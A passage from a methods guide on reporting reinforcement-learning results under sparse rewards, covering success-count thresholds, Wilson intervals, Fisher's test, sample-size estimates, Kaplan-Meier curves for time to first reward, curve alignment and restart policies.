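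Any threshold in the gap between the groups gives the same count, but a threshold of 0.95 lies above the gap and would cut the count to five. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to invent learning algorithms, has a similarly clear case in Mountain Car. Runs either solve the task with a return of about −130 or fail at −200, so any cutoff between those values works.

Fixing the rules in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever ones favour their method. Verma describes a comparison in which one training method had the highest accuracy at step 40, while another reached the highest reward over the full 100 steps. Someone who chose the measure afterwards could have declared either method the winner.

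### How the definition changes the count

*Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) reports success counts for PPO agents with different kinds of memory, the part of a network that carries information from one step to the next. Some agents also had an exploration bonus, either E3B or NovelD, which gives extra reward for unfamiliar observations. Each combination had ten runs of 20 million steps.

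In one of the tasks, MysteryPath, the agent has to cross a grid along an invisible path. A wrong step sends it back to the start, but the path stays the same for the rest of the episode, so the agent benefits from remembering which steps were safe. In the sparse version, it receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before that.

Malegaonkar and colleagues tested each agent on 20 episodes about every 82,000 training steps. A run passed if its success rate averaged 30% over five consecutive tests.

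| Memory | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | 0/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| RetNet | 1/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| Mamba-2 | 8/10 | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| LSTM | 0/10 | 0/10 | 3/10 |
| GRU | 0/10 | 1/10 | 2/10 |

With either bonus, GatedDeltaNet went from no successes to ten. GRU, an older design, reached only one or two. The success threshold is well above the level that agents typically reached without a bonus, so it was probably chosen after some results were in.

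#### Brief successes

Under this rule, a run passes even if it reaches 30% only briefly. Malegaonkar and colleagues also list each run's average success rate over the last fifth of training. No GRU run averaged above 21%, so the few that passed did not sustain 30%.

Mamba-2 runs without a bonus averaged 20% at the end and none was above 30%, yet eight of them passed. An agent with a steady success rate of 20% will succeed in at least 30 of 100 test episodes about 1% of the time. Each run had about 240 overlapping sets of five tests in which this could happen, so some of the eight may have passed by luck.

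In another task, MemoryS13, the agent sees an object, walks down a corridor and has to choose the matching object at the end. Guessing succeeds half the time. The table applies four rules to the same ten runs of Mamba-2 with E3B:

| Rule | Runs that pass |
|---|---|
| At least 75% over five consecutive tests, at any time | 10/10 |
| Above 60% over the last fifth of training | 7/10 |
| Above 75% over the last fifth | 6/10 |
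| Above 90% over the last fifth | 5/10 |

Three of the runs learned the task and then lost it, finishing at 51% or lower. Luck can't explain their earlier success, because a guessing agent has less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting 75 or more of 100 episodes right. Requiring 75% on a single 20-episode test would be a much weaker standard, because a guessing agent would pass about 2% of the time and almost certainly pass at least once in 240 tests.

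The choice of rule can reverse a comparison. Without a bonus, nine Mamba-2 runs passed under each of the first two rules. With E3B, ten passed under the first rule and seven under the second. E3B therefore seems to help slightly under the first rule and hurt under the second, though chance could easily produce either difference.

The first rule makes sense if the researcher saves copies of the network during training and can use the best one. That copy should be tested again, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck. If only the final network will be used, the count should depend on that network's performance.

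#### The budget

On MemoryS13, eight of ten GatedDeltaNet runs passed the 75% rule without a bonus. The median among those eight was 12.6 million steps, so only four would have counted if training had stopped at that point. With NovelD, all ten runs passed, after a median of 0.7 million steps. The success counts with and without NovelD are therefore 10 and 8 with the full budget, but would probably have been close to 10 and 4 with the shorter one. Both comparisons are valid, but a success fraction means little unless the training budget is reported with it.

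### The Wilson interval

Counting successes in a few runs gives only a rough estimate of q, the chance that a new run will succeed. When every run succeeds, the bootstrap and the usual formula (1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate) both give a confidence interval of zero width.

The Wilson interval avoids this problem by testing every possible value of q and keeping those that are compatible with the observed share p̂. According to *Reinforcement learning enabled turnkey soliton generation in a 4H-SiC microresonator* (2026), this amounts to inverting a standard test for proportions. A value of q stays in the interval if

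|p̂ − q| ≤ z√(q(1 − q)/n),

where n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The standard error depends on the q being tested, so it doesn't vanish when every run succeeds. Solving for q gives the two ends of the interval:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

For three successes in five runs, p̂ is 0.6 and the formula gives (0.984 ± 0.576)/1.768, or about 23% to 88%. When all n runs succeed, the lower end of the interval simplifies to n/(n + 3.84).

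| Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 3/5 | 23% to 88% |
| 5/5 | 57% to 100% |
| 7/10 | 40% to 89% |
| 10/10 | 72% to 100% |
| 14/20 | 48% to 85% |
| 35/50 | 56% to 81% |
| 70/100 | 60% to 78% |

The interval depends only on the number of successes and the number of runs. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports ten trials for each robot task and method, so it prints a single table that lists the interval for each number of successes from 0 to 10, where readers can look up any result.

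A method that fails 40% of the time could still succeed in all five of its runs. To get a confidence interval whose lower end is 90%, a researcher needs 35 successes in a row. Showing that a method is unreliable takes far fewer runs. Two successes in five give an interval of 12% to 77%, which makes a success rate of 90% implausible.

With five runs and a true success rate of 70%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate in 97% of experiments, compared with 80% for the bootstrap. But its coverage can fall below 95%. If the true rate is 97%, the interval misses it whenever a run fails, because even one failure lowers the upper end to 96.4%. The interval then contains the true rate only 86% of the time.

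The Clopper–Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage, but it is wider than the Wilson interval. For five successes in five runs, it starts at 48% instead of 57%. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, uses the Clopper–Pearson interval.

#### What counts as one run

The intervals assume that n counts independent training runs. *Probe with Participation Trophies* tests its models on 200 questions and notes that these do not count as 200 training seeds.

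In *LLMs as MDP Designers*, each trial includes both generating the training set-up and training the robot policy, so the paper's intervals reflect failures at either stage.

### Comparing two methods

Suppose method A succeeds in five of five runs and method B in two of five. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference this large if the two methods were equally reliable, with the total fixed at seven successes. There are 252 ways to assign five of the ten runs to A. All five of A's runs are successes in 21 of these, and all five of B's are in another 21, so the p-value is 42/252, or 0.17.

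So a gap between 100% and 40% success is weak evidence with five runs each. With ten runs each, the same percentages (10/10 and 4/10) give p = 0.01.

| Runs per method | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3/3 against 0/3 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 5/5 against 2/5 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 5/5 against 1/5 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 10/10 against 6/10 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 10/10 against 5/10 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 10/10 against 4/10 | 0.01 |

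With three runs per method, no result can reach the usual 0.05 threshold. *RLDISCOVER* attributes an improvement on Lunar Lander mainly to all three runs of its new algorithm landing, while one of three baseline runs crashed. Fisher's test gives p = 1 for 3/3 against 2/3, so these counts are no evidence that the new algorithm is more reliable.

The results on MysteryPath are much clearer. GatedDeltaNet's change from 0/10 to 10/10 has a p-value of about 0.00001, while GRU's change from 0/10 to 2/10 has a p-value of 0.47.

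Requiring that two Wilson intervals not overlap is a stricter check than Fisher's test. With 10/10 and 5/10 successful runs, the intervals are 72% to 100% and 24% to 76%, which overlap slightly, although Fisher's test gives p = 0.03.

#### Shared seeds

When an experiment trains both methods on the same seeds, *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses McNemar's exact test, which uses only the seeds where one method succeeded and the other failed. If method A succeeds on all ten seeds and B on four, the test uses the six seeds where only A succeeded. If each method were equally likely to be the one that succeeded on each of these seeds, the same method would succeed on all six with probability 2 × (1/2)^6, or about 0.03.

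In this example, the paired test gives weaker evidence than Fisher's. Pairing helps only if a seed that is good for one method tends to be good for the other. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between runs that shared their initial weights and first batch of experience, so sharing seeds between two different algorithms probably helps little.

When a study runs many comparisons at a threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty of those between equally good methods will look significant by chance. *Probe with Participation Trophies* also reports its results with a correction for all 290 of its tests.

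#### Two groups of five from one algorithm

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), Henderson, Islam and colleagues showed how misleading five runs can be. They trained TRPO, a predecessor of PPO, ten times with identical settings on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two mean curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and a t-test averaged over the whole of training gave p = 0.0016.

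That p-value exaggerates how unusual the result was. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so an exact test that compares the observed division with all the others can't give a p-value below 1/126, or 0.008. A team that had trained only one of the groups could still have published a misleading curve. The experiment shows how much small groups of runs can differ in general, but it doesn't measure how often sparse-reward runs fail, because HalfCheetah has a dense reward.

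### How many runs are needed

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, an experiment needs 9 runs if the failure rate is 30%, 29 if it is 10%, and 299 if it is 1%. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a rough estimate of the number needed. The rule also works in reverse, so if none of 30 runs fails, the failure rate is probably below about 10%.

Comparing two methods takes many more runs. Suppose that their true success rates are q₁ and q₂, and that the researcher wants an 80% chance (called 80% power) of finding the difference at the 5% significance level. The approximate number of runs per method is

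n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [q₁(1 − q₁) + q₂(1 − q₂)] / (q₁ − q₂)².

| True success rates | Runs per method |
|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | about 20 |
| 70% and 90% | about 60 |
| 80% and 90% | about 200 |
| 90% and 95% | about 430 |

Fisher's test is slightly conservative, so it needs more runs, about 70 per method, to distinguish success rates of 70% and 90%. With ten runs per method, it would detect that difference about 6% of the time. A non-significant result from ten runs per method is therefore very poor evidence that two methods are equally reliable.

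#### When a smaller budget is enough

Verma gives much smaller numbers for training language models: 16 runs per method to detect a difference of 5 percentage points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. The formula is essentially the same, but with 2σ² in place of the expression in square brackets, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. Verma uses a σ of 0.05, which is reasonable when all the runs end close together.

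Split outcomes have a much larger spread. If 70% of runs score 1 and the rest score 0, σ is 0.46, and detecting a rise in the success rate from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 runs per method. With a σ of 0.05, the formula would give only 16 runs per method for that comparison, and a single run per method for distinguishing 70% from 90%.

Verma rightly stresses that σ must come from repeated training runs of the same set-up, but an estimate from a few trial runs can be far too low. For example, three successful runs scoring 0.94, 0.95 and 0.96 have a standard deviation of 0.01, even if the next run fails.

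Henderson and colleagues suggest estimating how many runs are needed rather than using a fixed number. Their method is to multiply every observed score by, for instance, 1.25 and check how often resampled data would reveal the improvement. For split outcomes this simulates the wrong kind of improvement, because a failed run with a score of 0 stays at 0. A better simulation would turn some failures into successes.

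#### The cost

One run on sparse MysteryPath took Malegaonkar and colleagues about 13.6 hours on one GPU. At that rate, comparing two methods on this one task with 60 runs each would take about 1,600 GPU-hours.

Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Position* that many highly cited experiments, which used one, three or five runs, would need at least 20 to 50 times as much computing to give reliable intervals. They consider this impractical for most research and recommend more controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. For split outcomes, that could mean testing one suspected cause of failure directly. Ten runs per condition are enough to show a large effect, such as the change from 0/10 to 10/10 on MysteryPath, but not small differences in reliability. A researcher who can't do hundreds of runs can still report the count and its wide interval.

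### What a count leaves out

A success count doesn't distinguish a run that barely passes from one that performs perfectly. On MysteryPath, E3B raised GRU's average success rate over the last fifth of training from 14% to 18%. With ten runs each, the 95% interval for the gain was 3 to 6 percentage points, so the improvement was small but clear. A count of runs that finished above 30% would be 0/10 with or without E3B.

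The final scores in that experiment also have no natural threshold. The table shows how many of the ten E3B runs finished above each level:

| Memory | Above 15% | Above 30% | Above 40% | Above 50% | Above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mamba-2 | 10 | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RetNet | 10 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| GatedDeltaNet | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Each kind of memory produced a single group of similar scores. Mamba-2's scores ranged from 26% to 41%, and raising the success threshold from 30% to 40% reduces the number of successful Mamba-2 runs from eight to one. Reporting "8 of 10 succeeded" would wrongly suggest that the runs split into distinct groups of successes and failures. The mean and the individual scores describe these runs better, and a performance profile shows the count at every threshold.

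When scores form two groups, counting the runs that passed has an advantage over averaging scores, because stretching or compressing the scale doesn't change the count. On MemoryS13, Malegaonkar and colleagues found that E3B made different kinds of memory perform more alike. The effect was clear in raw success rates but almost disappeared on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. They therefore also reported counts, which rose from 0/10 to 10/10 for the three kinds of memory that had failed without a bonus.

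When two methods have different success fractions, averaging over only the successful runs can make the better method look worse. Suppose method A succeeds in five of ten runs, scoring 0.95 in each. Method B matches A in those five and also succeeds in the other five, scoring 0.75 in each. The average among successes is 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B, although B does at least as well in every run. Reporting the number of successful runs next to that average prevents readers from mistakenly ranking A above B.

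## Measuring the time to first reward separately

A success count groups runs that never found the reward with runs that found it but didn't learn from it. Counting the runs that found the reward separates the two groups.

Luo reports both counts for Deep Sea, with 15 runs of about 12,000 episodes for each algorithm and depth. A run counted as solving the task if its average return over the last fifth of training was at least 0.495, half of the best possible return.

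| Algorithm | Rows | Runs that found the reward | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disco103 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| A2C | 12 | 13 | 11 |
| Disco103 with a bonus for varied actions | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Disco103 with a bonus for varied actions | 12 | 9 | 4 |
| PPO | 10 | 6 | 4 |

The last two rows have the same success fraction, 4 out of 15. Nine of the 11 failed PPO runs never found the reward, compared with six of the 11 failed runs for Disco103 with the bonus. The other failed runs found the reward but still failed. On the 8-row grid, every run of Disco103 with the bonus found the reward, but six still failed.

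For these counts, Luo looked for a positive return in a log written at intervals, which can miss an isolated success. Another set of runs recorded every arrival at the goal. On 14 rows, A2C found the reward in 12 of those 15 runs, compared with 7 of the 15 runs checked with the periodic log. Chance may explain part of the gap, but recording the exact step of the first arrival adds almost no work and leaves no doubt about whether a run found the reward.

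### Why the average over finished searches misleads

Consider ten runs, each with a budget of 10 million steps. Seven find the reward, after 0.4, 1.0, 1.6, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 7.2 million steps. The other three don't find it within the budget. Statisticians call the search times of these three runs censored, because we know only that each is longer than 10 million steps.

The seven runs that found the reward took 3 million steps on average. This underestimates the method's average time because it leaves out the three slowest runs. A less reliable method that found the reward in only two runs out of ten, after 0.4 and 1.0 million steps, would average 0.7 million and seem about four times as fast. A smaller budget also lowers the average. If the first method's runs had stopped at 2 million steps, only three would have found the reward, and their average would be 1 million.

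When few runs succeed, the average time to first reward among the successful ones depends almost entirely on the budget. If each episode has the same small chance of success, the successful searches end at times spread evenly over the budget, so their average is about half of it. In Deep Sea with random actions and a budget of 10,000 episodes, successful searches would average about 4,870 episodes on 16 rows and 4,990 on 20 rows, although the true averages are 65,536 and about a million.

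*Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026), which records when training runs cross a threshold, keeps the runs that never cross it because dropping them would remove the slowest. It averages only the runs that crossed, but always reports the share that did not. Malegaonkar and colleagues similarly report that GRU with the E3B bonus took 16.8 million steps to reach the threshold on sparse MysteryPath, with "1/10" next to the number to show that it comes from a single run. Without a bonus, the entry is "never (0/10)".

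### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the share of runs still searching at each point in training, and it uses the unfinished runs for as long as they lasted. *OSCAR* (2026) applies it to robots that wait for an obstacle to move. If a robot takes a detour before the path clears, its waiting time is censored. For training runs, the estimate is

S(t) = product of (1 − d_j/n_j) over all times t_j up to t at which some run finds the reward,

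where d_j is the number of runs that find it at t_j and n_j is the number still searching just before.

Suppose that a power cut had ended one of the three unsuccessful runs after 2 million steps.

| Million steps | Event | Runs still searching just before | Multiply by | Estimated share still searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Reward found | 10 | 9/10 | 0.90 |
| 1.0 | Reward found | 9 | 8/9 | 0.80 |
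| 1.6 | Reward found | 8 | 7/8 | 0.70 |
| 2.0 | Power cut | 7 | – | 0.70 |
| 2.4 | Reward found | 6 | 5/6 | 0.58 |
| 3.6 | Reward found | 5 | 4/5 | 0.47 |
| 4.8 | Reward found | 4 | 3/4 | 0.35 |
| 7.2 | Reward found | 3 | 2/3 | 0.23 |
| 10.0 | Budget ends | 2 | – | 0.23 |

The interrupted run counts in the first three steps of the calculation and is excluded after that. An estimated 77% of runs find the reward within 10 million steps. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give 70%, even though it had only a fifth of the budget. Dropping it entirely would give 78%, which is close here but ignores its 2 million steps of unsuccessful search.

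If every unsuccessful run lasts for the whole budget, the Kaplan–Meier formula is unnecessary because the estimate is just the observed share of runs that have not yet received a reward. This agrees with a result that *Too much information* (2022) states for data without censoring. In the original example, the share falls in steps of 0.1 and ends at 0.3. Kaplan–Meier helps when some runs crash or have different budgets.

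The method assumes that runs stopped early would have gone on to find the reward at the same rate as the runs that continued. This holds when a power cut stops the runs, but if a researcher stops them because they look hopeless, the estimated share of successful searches will be too high.

#### Summarizing the curve

The median is the time at which the curve first falls to 0.5 or below, which is 3.6 million steps in the table. The mean is harder to estimate because it depends on how long the unfinished searches would have taken. As *Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) points out, a mean based on the Kaplan–Meier curve is not well defined if the longest observation is censored.

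A restricted mean avoids this by counting each search only up to the budget. It equals the area under the curve. The restricted mean is (21 + 30)/10, or 5.1 million steps, for the original ten runs and 8.1 million for the method that found the reward only twice, so the more reliable method now ranks higher.

Luo uses restricted means to measure how quickly agents recover when a task changes partway through training. In one test, the reward moved and Luo emptied a DQN agent's stored experience at the same moment. The agent then had 87,000 steps to recover. Only 6 of 18 runs reached 90% of the best possible score, and the restricted mean was 78,200 steps. The six successful runs must have averaged about 60,600 steps, so reporting only their mean would have made recovery look much faster.

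The restricted mean still depends on the budget. If no run succeeds, it equals the length of the observation window, as *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026) notes. The ratio of two methods' restricted means then partly reflects when the researcher chose to stop.

#### Comparing two methods

*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) compares how long exploration methods take to solve a task, using ten runs per method. It counts the time as ten million frames if an agent never solved the task, and compares the average times with a t-test. If the training budget was ten million frames, those averages would be restricted means, which are legitimate summaries. But the t-test treats the capped values as exact measurements, and it is unreliable for small samples with many identical values.

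The log-rank test is designed for censored times. Each time a run finds the reward, the test compares how many runs of each method found it with how many would be expected to if both methods were equally good, given how many runs of each were still searching. A run that ends without finding the reward counts as searching until it stops.

Few reinforcement-learning papers seem to apply survival analysis to training runs, but it is easier to find in tests of trained policies. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) uses Kaplan–Meier curves to show how long robot policies take to move objects between bins. An attempt that runs out of time is censored. If the robot drops an object out of reach, the attempt gets an infinite completion time, so the curve of completed attempts levels off below 100%.

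This distinction is harder to make for training runs. We can see when an object is lost, but a run that has found no reward after 10 million steps might still find one.

Arkhangelskiy also shows why the whole curve is worth plotting. One policy ranked third of four by restricted mean but first by its chance of beating a human operator's time, because it was often quick but also often failed. Two search curves can likewise cross when one exploration method finds the reward early or not at all and another finds it slowly but reliably.

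### Aligning runs at the moment of learning

Once the search times are on a separate plot, the learning curves don't have to start at the same step. In 1953, Hayes proposed a "backward learning curve" for psychology experiments. The researcher chooses a performance criterion, aligns the curves at the point where each learner first meets it, and averages them.

Smith and Ell demonstrate the difference with 50 simulated learners who answer 100 blocks of six questions. Each learner starts near chance, at 50% correct, and jumps to nearly 100% at a random moment. The jumps happen around block 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 32 blocks. The ordinary average again rises gradually. Smith and Ell then align the learners' curves at the point where each learner begins a long run of blocks with at least five of six answers correct. The average of the aligned curves rises in one sharp step.

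#### How the criterion exaggerates the jump

Smith and Ell also point out that the alignment makes the jump look larger than it is. The block just before the aligned point must score below 83%, because otherwise the successful series would have started earlier, and the blocks just after it must all score 83% or above. The alignment therefore excludes lucky scores just before the criterion and unlucky ones just after it.

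In an extreme case, the aligned curve can jump even if the learner never improves. A learner with a constant 75% chance of answering correctly would average 59% in blocks below the criterion and 89% in blocks that meet it. If the criterion required only a short series of good blocks, this learner's aligned curve would show a jump of 30 percentage points.

To check whether this had affected their results, Smith and Ell simulated 676 kinds of learner, one for each combination of 26 ability levels before the jump (50% to 75%) and 26 after it (75% to 100%). They ran each kind 10,000 times and compared the observed jumps with the true ones. People in their experiments had scored about 55% before the criterion and 96% after it. Simulated learners with those scores had true abilities of about 56% and 96%, so nearly all of the observed jump was real.

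The check worked well because both success rates were far from the criterion of five out of six. A learner that succeeds 55% of the time rarely meets it by luck, and one that succeeds 96% of the time rarely misses it. The check would need a correction for an agent whose success rate rises from 60% to 80%.

#### Aligning on the first reward

*A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* starts the aligned curves for its navigation agents when the average episode length first drops below 180 steps, just under the 200-step limit. Because this criterion depends on performance, it may introduce some selection bias.

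Under a sparse reward, a researcher can align the runs on the first reward instead. The alignment point doesn't depend on anything that happens afterwards, so this can't bias the selection towards runs that go on to do well. By definition, scores before that point are zero and the first rewarded episode is a success, so neither is evidence of learning. The curve should start with the next episode. If an agent succeeds in 10% of its episodes and never improves, its curve will then correctly stay at about 10%.

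The aligned curve leaves out every run that never finds the reward. An algorithm that finds the reward in only one run out of ten but then learns quickly would have an excellent aligned curve, so the share of runs included must appear next to the plot, along with the success fraction.

With a fixed training budget, a run that finds the reward late has few steps left, so the right-hand end of the aligned curve includes only runs that found it early. If late finders learn more slowly, for instance because a long search has damaged their networks, this part of the curve will overstate average performance across all the runs. The navigation agents avoided this problem because each trained for another 6 million steps after its own starting point. Another solution is to end the plot at the last point that every included run reached.

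Aligning the curves also hides any advantage in the search. Some of the navigation agents trained in mazes where a shortcut was open more often, and they typically began learning sooner. Their aligned curves don't show this, so comparing total training time also requires the search times.

#### When learning starts later

Learning can come well after the first reward. Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*, let ten thirsty mice explore a maze with 64 end points, one of which had water. One mouse found the water after 75 seconds, but its rate of collecting water rose fivefold only at 1,380 seconds. If such delays differ between runs, the average of curves aligned on the first reward will again look gradual. Plotting the individual runs as thin lines would reveal the different delays.

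Rosenberg and colleagues also plotted performance against the number of rewards received so far. Wrong turns on the way to the water fell by a factor of about 2.7 for every ten rewards. This scale would suit reinforcement learning too, because it shows how much an agent improves with each success, however long each one takes.

### When to restart a search

Search times can also help a researcher decide whether to abandon a run and start again with a new seed. Suppose that each attempt has a cut-off of B steps and succeeds with probability q. On average, (1 − q)/q attempts fail before the first success, and each costs B steps. The expected cost of one success is therefore

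mean cost of a successful run + B(1 − q)/q.

Lorenz (2017), in *Runtime Distributions and Criteria for Restarts*, uses the same formula. In the original example, B is 10 million, q is 0.7 and successful searches take 3 million steps on average, so the expected number of steps to find the reward is about 7.3 million. *Switching between Numerical Black-box Optimization Algorithms with Warm-starting Policies* (2022) uses a shorter calculation that gives the same result. It divides the steps used in all runs by the number of successes, which in this example is 51 million divided by 7.

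The estimate is rough because, even if the 3 million were exact, the Wilson interval for q (40% to 89%) would allow an expected number of steps between about 4 million and 18 million.

Whether restarts save episodes depends on how the chance of finding the reward changes during a run. If the chance is a constant p per episode, an attempt succeeds by the cut-off with probability q and uses q/p episodes on average. A success then takes 1/p episodes on average whatever the cut-off, so restarts neither help nor harm. The table applies the formula to the three earlier models of the search, assuming that a restart draws a new p where p differs between runs.

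| Model | No restarts | Restart after 1,000 episodes | Restart after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same p = 0.001 in every run | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| p differs between runs (gamma, a = 1, mean 0.001) | infinite | about 1,390 | about 1,050 |
| p shrinks (0.01 × 0.99^t) | infinite | about 660 | about 150 |

In the last two models, a run that has already searched for a long time has worse prospects than a new one. A DQN agent in Deep Sea is a good candidate for a restart if it has missed the treasure and now rarely takes random actions. Restarts can do harm when a run's prospects improve with time. A restart erases the progress of an agent that systematically works through untried actions, and a cut-off shorter than the minimum time the agent needs to reach the reward would make success impossible.

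By Lorenz's test, restarts help if the median search time is less than half the mean, because restarting whenever a search reaches the median time makes the average search time with restarts at most twice the median. If more than half of runs would eventually find the reward but some never would, the median is finite and the mean is infinite, so the test is always met.

#### Choosing the cut-off

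Ten runs are too few to choose a cut-off well. In the original example, the estimated number of steps needed to find the reward is 7.3 million with a cut-off of 10 million steps, 5.5 million with a cut-off of 4.8 million, and 4 million with a cut-off of 0.4 million. The last estimate depends on a single run that found the reward at exactly 0.4 million steps. If the chance of finding the reward were constant, the true numbers would be the same for every cut-off, and because only seven runs found the reward, luck could easily produce these differences. A researcher should test a promising cut-off on new runs.

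In *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons*, Cebrián and Cantador (2007) trained small neural networks to classify thyroid disease, with 1,000 runs for each of eight network sizes. They measured how long each run took to reach a target error. With three hidden units, the average was 889 epochs (passes through the data) and the standard deviation was 1,566. The times had a heavy tail, which they attributed to initial weights that led some runs to poor solutions.

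The best fixed cut-off was 418 epochs, which lowered the expected time to about 547 epochs, a saving of nearly 40%. Another rule makes each attempt several times longer than the one before and needs no knowledge of the distribution. It saved between 9% and 23%, depending on how fast the attempts grew.

This was supervised learning, with no search for a reward, so the savings may not carry over. Training times also varied much less at some network sizes. With six hidden units, the standard deviation was only about 10% of the mean, so restarts could save little time.

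A researcher might prefer to stop only the runs that look bad. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) studies rules for restarting AI agents that seem to be failing at individual tasks. The gain depends on how early a rule restarts failing attempts and how rarely it restarts attempts that would have succeeded. Language models acting as judges flagged failures late and also flagged many successful attempts. The same trade-off applies to training runs, since a run that has just found its first reward may still have an average score near zero.

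Restarts don't help if the chance of success is practically zero from the start. After the language-model run with 156 steps of zero reward, Verma recommends deciding in advance to stop and change the task if the first few steps produce no reward.

### Restarts that hide failures

Restarting failed runs and publishing only the successful ones makes an unreliable method look perfect. If 30% of runs succeed, collecting five successes takes about 17 runs on average. A paper that shows only those five will appear to report 5 successes out of 5, with a Wilson interval of 57% to 100%, which excludes the true 30%. This can happen unintentionally, for example when a script relaunches runs that have earned no reward and overwrites their logs.

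Restarts are a legitimate part of a method if the paper counts the steps used in failed attempts. *COCO* (2016), a platform for comparing optimization algorithms, adds those steps to the time of the eventual success. Restarts then raise the success rate but generally don't change how good the algorithm looks, because the extra successes come later. In the ten-run example, a paper that showed only the successful searches would report that finding the reward took 3 million steps, when the researcher had used 7.3 million for each success.

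Researchers who deliberately keep only runs that have already found the reward should be equally open about doing so. Tavakoli and colleagues reported how few of their throwing runs qualified, so readers can tell that the results leave out most of the search.
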